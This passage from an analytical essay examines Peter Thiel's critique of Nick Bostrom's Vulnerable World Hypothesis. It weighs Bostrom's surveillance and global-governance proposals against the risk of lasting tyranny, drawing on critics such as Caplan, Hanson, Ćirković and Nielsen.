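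Bostrom favored speed more firmly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of age or disease. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he counts only the interests of people already living, and future generations might have reason to prefer more caution. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. The paper is hard to reconcile with the claim that he wants to stop all science.

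Bostrom does not appear to have answered Thiel in public.

### Palantir and the question of consistency

In a June 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist who wanted to freeze technology and control the world would probably be glad to have the surveillance tools that Palantir already makes. Douthat asked whether Thiel might be hastening the outcome he feared.

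Thiel replied that he obviously did not think he was doing that. He then returned to the subject of stagnation, arguing that the world had already submitted to "peace and safety" for 50 years. His examples were the U.S. Food and Drug Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions he said other countries follow in practice. This may be evidence that regulation can spread without a world government, but it doesn't answer the question about Palantir.

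Thiel could make a better defense, which is that a national surveillance system leaves other countries outside it, while he objects to a power that leaves no one outside. But this defense has limits. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, an essay hostile to Thiel, name American immigration enforcement, the Israeli military and Britain's health service among Palantir's customers. Software that several governments already use would be useful to anyone who later united them.

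Cesarale and Pasquinelli also quote an essay that Thiel presented in 2004, about a year after he co-founded Palantir. He suggested considering Echelon instead of the United Nations and its endless debates. Echelon is a secret system through which the United States and its allies share intercepted communications, and Thiel saw it as a route to a worldwide American peace. So he once looked to secret cross-border surveillance for the security that he now suspects Bostrom of wanting. In San Francisco, by contrast, he listed "financial surveillance" among the features of an Antichrist-like system and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

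In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, an analysis for Baptist News Global, Smiley (2026) argues that Thiel himself is a good candidate for the Antichrist because he has the wealth, the influence and the technology to help a state watch its citizens. Lichtenberg complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses.

These are fair questions about Thiel's consistency and motives, but they don't affect whether he reads Bostrom correctly. Comparing his summary with the paper reveals errors that would be there even if he had no stake in the surveillance contractor Palantir.

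### Rome, Aspen and Nashville

Thiel has also written two essays on the Antichrist with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious journal. *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) discusses how the Antichrist will conquer the world, starting with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626). Thiel and Wolfe interpret Bacon's island as secretly ruled by the Antichrist, with scientists who give him the planes and submarines he needs for a global empire. This Antichrist gains power by advancing science, unlike the one Thiel described in San Francisco, who gains it by promising to stop science.

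The second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appeared in July 2026. Lichtenberg presents it as a portrait of a regulator who uses fears of AI, climate change and nuclear war to gain authority. But the long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI's belief that he was living in the last days. It comes closest to the argument about Bostrom in an attack on the theologian Hans Küng, whose plan for peace through a shared world ethic reminds Thiel of the Antichrist's promise.

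Thiel's lectures in Rome in March 2026 stayed closer to the Hoover interview. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026) reports that he described the Antichrist as an administrator who gathers global power by promising to manage AI, climate or nuclear risk. Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous", according to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026).

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting human beings in the age of AI. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30, Thiel said that Leo was in effect working for the Chinese Communists. According to the National Catholic Reporter, his reasoning was that the encyclical might persuade American policymakers to regulate AI, but China's leaders would ignore it, so only the United States would slow down. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Villanova University, told the newspaper that this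 was a wartime mentality in which anyone who is not an ally works for the enemy.

Thiel's objection to Leo differs from his objection to Bostrom, and together they rule out nearly every kind of restraint on AI that could work. He says China wins if America restrains AI alone, but he sees the beginnings of a one-world state if all countries restrain it together. The argument about China also depends on the kind of race that worries Bostrom. Thiel was less sure of China's behavior in 2024, when he told Rogan that the Communist Party might slow AI down for fear of losing control.

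Thiel repeated the lectures in Nashville in the autumn of 2026, speaking for about six hours over four Mondays, according to *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* (Motycka). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes recordings of two of the evenings that Politico had obtained. Thiel again presented AI regulation as a path to centralized control. He said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", and he accused Barack Obama and the pope of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. Obama had urged Democrats to develop a plan for AI, which would be a matter for one country's legislature rather than a world government.

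That September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The proposal is closer to Bostrom's differential technological development than to a halt to science. Tuddenham contrasts it with Thiel's opposition to regulation but reports no response from Thiel to Amodei.

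## Whether the measures Bostrom describes would lead to tyranny

Thiel misreports the paper in several places, but his main objection does not depend on those errors. He thinks any authority able to prevent every catastrophe would be an inescapable tyranny. Even if Bostrom does not want such a tyranny, he could still be arguing for the powers it would need.

Totalitarian governments try to control private life as well as public life, whereas an ordinary dictator may leave people alone if they stay out of politics. Totalitarian governments usually enforce an official ideology, ban opposition parties and suppress dissent by extreme means.

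By this definition, Bostrom does not advocate totalitarianism. He gives one reason for stronger powers and declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them. The powers he describes are meant to stop acts such as mass murder, and he has no ideology to enforce. Whether they would make totalitarianism possible, whatever their builders intended, is a separate question, and Bostrom concedes a good deal on it.

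Bostrom argues only for a capacity to suppress what a very large majority strongly condemns, but this limit is weaker than it looks. It would exclude a campaign against a popular opposition party, but not one against a small sect that nearly everyone hates. It also describes only the system's intended use, and cameras that can record a bomb plot can record a meeting of dissidents just as well.

### What Bostrom concedes

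Bostrom writes that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. Total surveillance could let an intolerant majority or the followers of a dominant ideology impose their views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow an experiment that showed people a better way to live.

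This is very close to Thiel's complaint that a one-world state would leave nowhere outside it. East Germans could at least compare their country with West Germany.

In a footnote, Bostrom also imagines rulers willing to kill a large part of their own population to keep power. Today that would usually provoke revolt and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both obstacles. He takes some comfort in the same technology weakening the motive, since the police could keep a ruler in office without massacres and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a good living. This applies only to rulers who want power or wealth, because a regime that killed for ideological reasons, as the Nazis did, would still have its motive.

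Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on "turnkey totalitarianism". Sanchez imagined a country with compulsory cameras in every home, which officials switch on only with a warrant. Even after officials had obeyed the law scrupulously for years, the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a single panicked or malicious government could turn them against the public.

### Structured transparency

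Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the surveillance system operated. An official would then see only the information needed for a legitimate decision, with identities hidden where possible. Bostrom thinks clever institutional design, machine learning and cryptography might produce a system that catches plotters and still resists misuse.

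One of Bostrom's footnotes gives an example of how the public might take part. When the software flagged something suspicious, it would send an anonymous version of the recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens. If at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation, the authorities would receive the version that identified the person. Such a panel could stop an officer from spying on a former spouse, but it would protect a despised minority less, because only ten of its members would have to be hostile.

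Bostrom doesn't claim that structured transparency would work in practice. He warns that someone might subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out, or that design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a perfect system might inspire other governments to build their own without the democratic safeguards.

The safeguard has a further problem that he does not discuss. It depends on parties who can refuse permission, and whoever captured a world government could appoint the judges and inspectors who grant it. Separate states could do better, because each could hold a veto over the others' use of the system. Bostrom's definition of global governance allows this arrangement, so the danger depends partly on which form governments choose. But a veto would take time to exercise, and in Bostrom's worst case governments have only hours to act, so they would be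 under enormous pressure to skip the permissions.

### The passages that help Thiel

The list of four possibilities that Thiel read aloud at Stanford is poor evidence for his charge. Other passages serve him better.

Bostrom considers a country that will not monitor its citizens closely enough to stop the release of a pathogen that could kill billions. Even if it refuses because it "values personal freedom too highly", he calls it "a delinquent member of the international community". Few people would defend a right to privacy that left any citizen free to kill billions of foreigners, and Bostrom would accept another safeguard if it worked equally well. But his argument does remove the refuge that Thiel wants to keep, because every other government would oppose the one country that chose liberty.

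Bostrom also writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. He is stating the minimum needed to prevent devastation and doesn't recommend conquest. But people might have no say in the solution imposed on them, and he doesn't explain how the emergency powers would end.

The passage that best supports Thiel's reading comes at the end of the discussion of surveillance. Bostrom writes that even if a surveillance project increased the risk of totalitarianism overall, "it might be worth accepting that risk" for the sake of general protection. He says only "might", but because he says almost nothing about the downsides, readers cannot tell how much added risk he would consider too much.

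Bostrom argues that the added risk of tyranny could be zero or less, because a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. His scenarios make this plausible, since a government with public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter would be unlikely to adopt structured transparency.

The weakness of this argument is that an early system creates a danger even if the crisis never comes. Suppose a crisis has a one-in-five chance of happening and would always produce a surveillance state unless an early system were already in place. The early system would then reduce the overall risk of tyranny only if it were less than a fifth as likely to become tyrannical as a system built in a panic. A democracy with time to plan might manage that, but Bostrom gives no evidence that it would.

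### Comparing the two dangers

Neither Bostrom nor Thiel gives the probabilities needed to weigh the risk of devastation against the risk of tyranny. An example with invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a black ball, and that a system of surveillance and global governance would avert 80 percent of such cases. It would reduce the chance of devastation by 16 percentage points. Suppose it would also raise the chance of lasting tyranny by 10 points. If D is the badness of devastation and T the badness of tyranny, the system is worth building only if

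0.16 × D > 0.10 × T

This means tyranny must be less than 1.6 times as bad as devastation. The calculation leaves out the system's cost and any side benefits, such as less crime.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the chance of a black ball were 5 percent instead of 20, the system would be worth building only if tyranny were less than 0.4 times as bad as devastation. If instead the system raised the chance of tyranny by only 1 percentage point, with the other numbers unchanged, it would be worth building unless tyranny were at least 16 times as bad as devastation.

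Bostrom's definitions support Thiel's argument. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of human extinction, and the survivors of a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity might recover. But he defines an existential catastrophe to include "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value", and a permanent global tyranny could meet that definition. Anyone who cares as much about the distant future as Bostrom does would probably consider such a tyranny far more than 1.6 times as bad as a disaster that civilization survives. Given the numbers above, they should then refuse to build the system.

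But 15 percent is only the minimum, and some black balls might kill everyone. If extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad and nothing else matters by comparison, the system would be worth building as long as more than 62.5 percent of the disasters it averted would have ended in extinction, since 10 is 62.5 percent of 16. If half of the tyrannies eventually fell, the figure would drop to about 31 percent. Whether the system is worth building therefore depends greatly on whether a world tyranny would last.

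### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. A totalitarian regime survives only if it can find successors who still believe in it. In a passage that Econlib (2005) printed, Caplan argues that freer rivals make such successors hard to find. The regime must expose its future leaders to the outside world to avoid falling dangerously behind, and what they see there demoralizes them. A world government would not have this problem. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government".

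Caplan gives a reason, which Thiel does not, why a tyranny with no countries outside it would last. He also anticipated Thiel's charge. According to Econlib (2008), he warned that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks "could easily be paving the way" for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 percent, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. If Bostrom's measures doubled that chance, they would add 5 percentage points instead of the 10 in the example, and the break-even ratio would rise from 1.6 to 3.2.

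In *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin agrees with Thiel that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving away. Somin supports globalization, so someone can have this worry without sharing Thiel's suspicion of free trade.

This literature gives some support to Bostrom's excuse that the downsides were already well known. Even *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, cites Caplan's chapter.

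### Whether the system would do its job

Thiel's case would be even stronger if the system failed to prevent devastation, because people would then have given up their freedom for very little. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the solution to a dangerous arms race "trivial", since it could forbid states to use the weapon. One critic objects that governments often fail to do useful things they are able to do. For example, nearly every country pays farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful, because they benefit a small, well-organized group. Such groups could also gain control of a world government, and Bostrom offers no mechanism to keep it working for humanity as a whole.

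The same critic argues that a global surveillance state would have reasons to look for black balls. It would need better weapons than any potential rebels, and Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break away. The government would also be tempted to hold back ordinary invention, because a changing economy creates new rivals for power, and the world would then have the stagnation Thiel dislikes as well as the weapons Bostrom fears.

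Readers who defended Bostrom replied that the critic treats an analysis as a recommendation, though one thought Bostrom should have been clearer because so many people make this mistake. They also suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period. The critic answered that nobody knows a reliable way to take such powers back. The critic has the better argument, because structured transparency might limit how officials use the system but would not give them a reason to dismantle it.

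Robin Hanson, an economist who admires Bostrom's work, replied to an early version of the paper in November 2018. He thought it unfair to look for new benefits of stronger governance without also looking for new harms. In a later blog post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a world government might decay, forbid the settlement of space or pursue bad goals very competently. In another, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak government may be one reason societies have competed and adapted so well. A society under stronger government would face less competition, so it could keep following a harmful custom for longer.

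Hanson also doubted the premise, common among people in technology, that small groups could do more and more damage. He had never seen data showing such a trend, and he quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked for one and found nothing strong. On the index Sandberg used, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and Hanson feared that planning around extreme cases would likewise lead to bad policy.

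If Hanson is right, the 20 percent in the example should be lower. But the lack of a trend is limited evidence about future inventions. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry. Leahy said the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives", and he could not have learned from the history of explosives that he was wrong.

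### Alternatives to total surveillance

Some of the paper's critics also propose the third option that Thiel left vague. The critic who warned about a state eager to acquire weapons would speed up invention, so that antidotes such as cheap vaccines arrive before the dangers or soon after. Thiel would probably find this attractive. But an antidote has to reach almost everyone to offer much protection, while an attacker may need to use a weapon only once. This approach also cannot help against a technology that has no affordable defense, which is why Bostrom turns to surveillance.

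Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, proposes two milder measures as additions to Bostrom's policies. He describes them in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (2025), a comment in *Global Policy*, the journal that published Bostrom's paper.

The first is a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show which ones are black balls before anyone developed them. Ćirković compares Bostrom to a driver who despairs of a broken car because it has thousands of parts, when a mechanic with a rough mental map of the car could fix it. He admits that a map of technologies might be too complex to draw, but says experts have wrongly called many things impossible. Orville Wright, for instance, said no airplane would ever fly from New York to Paris.

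A good map would itself be dangerous, because it would also guide anyone who wanted to find a black ball. Bostrom notes in a footnote that studying a risk can increase it in this way. Governments would still have to stop people from using what the map showed, so the problem of enforcement would remain.

The second measure is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers and victims. Ćirković names the idea after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which turns more people into would-be destroyers, who seem to justify more surveillance.

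This would be a serious problem for Bostrom, because his remedy would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. But the main evidence for it is a novel, and there are real counterexamples, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that sought biological and nuclear weapons in democratic Japan. Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. On the same assumptions, doubling it would increase the risk by a similarly small amount. Ćirković, who defends Bostrom against some of his critics, accepts that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism, but only in proportion to the size of the threat.

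Nielsen starts from a position close to Thiel's. He calls Bostrom's remedy extreme, worth considering only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is about to arrive, and he doubts that any benefit would outweigh the harm. He would like to make protective technology profitable, perhaps by taxing companies for the harm their products do, so that safety does not depend on altruism. This could change which inventions arrive first without anyone watching individuals, but it would not stop a person who already had a black ball.

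For that case, Nielsen asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees of liberty and privacy, that would still detect catastrophic plots. He finds it encouraging that companies like Apple seem to have done relatively little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition.

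The comparison with Apple offers limited reassurance because Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen also writes that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes it hard to remedy abuses through competition, and hardest in a worldwide system.
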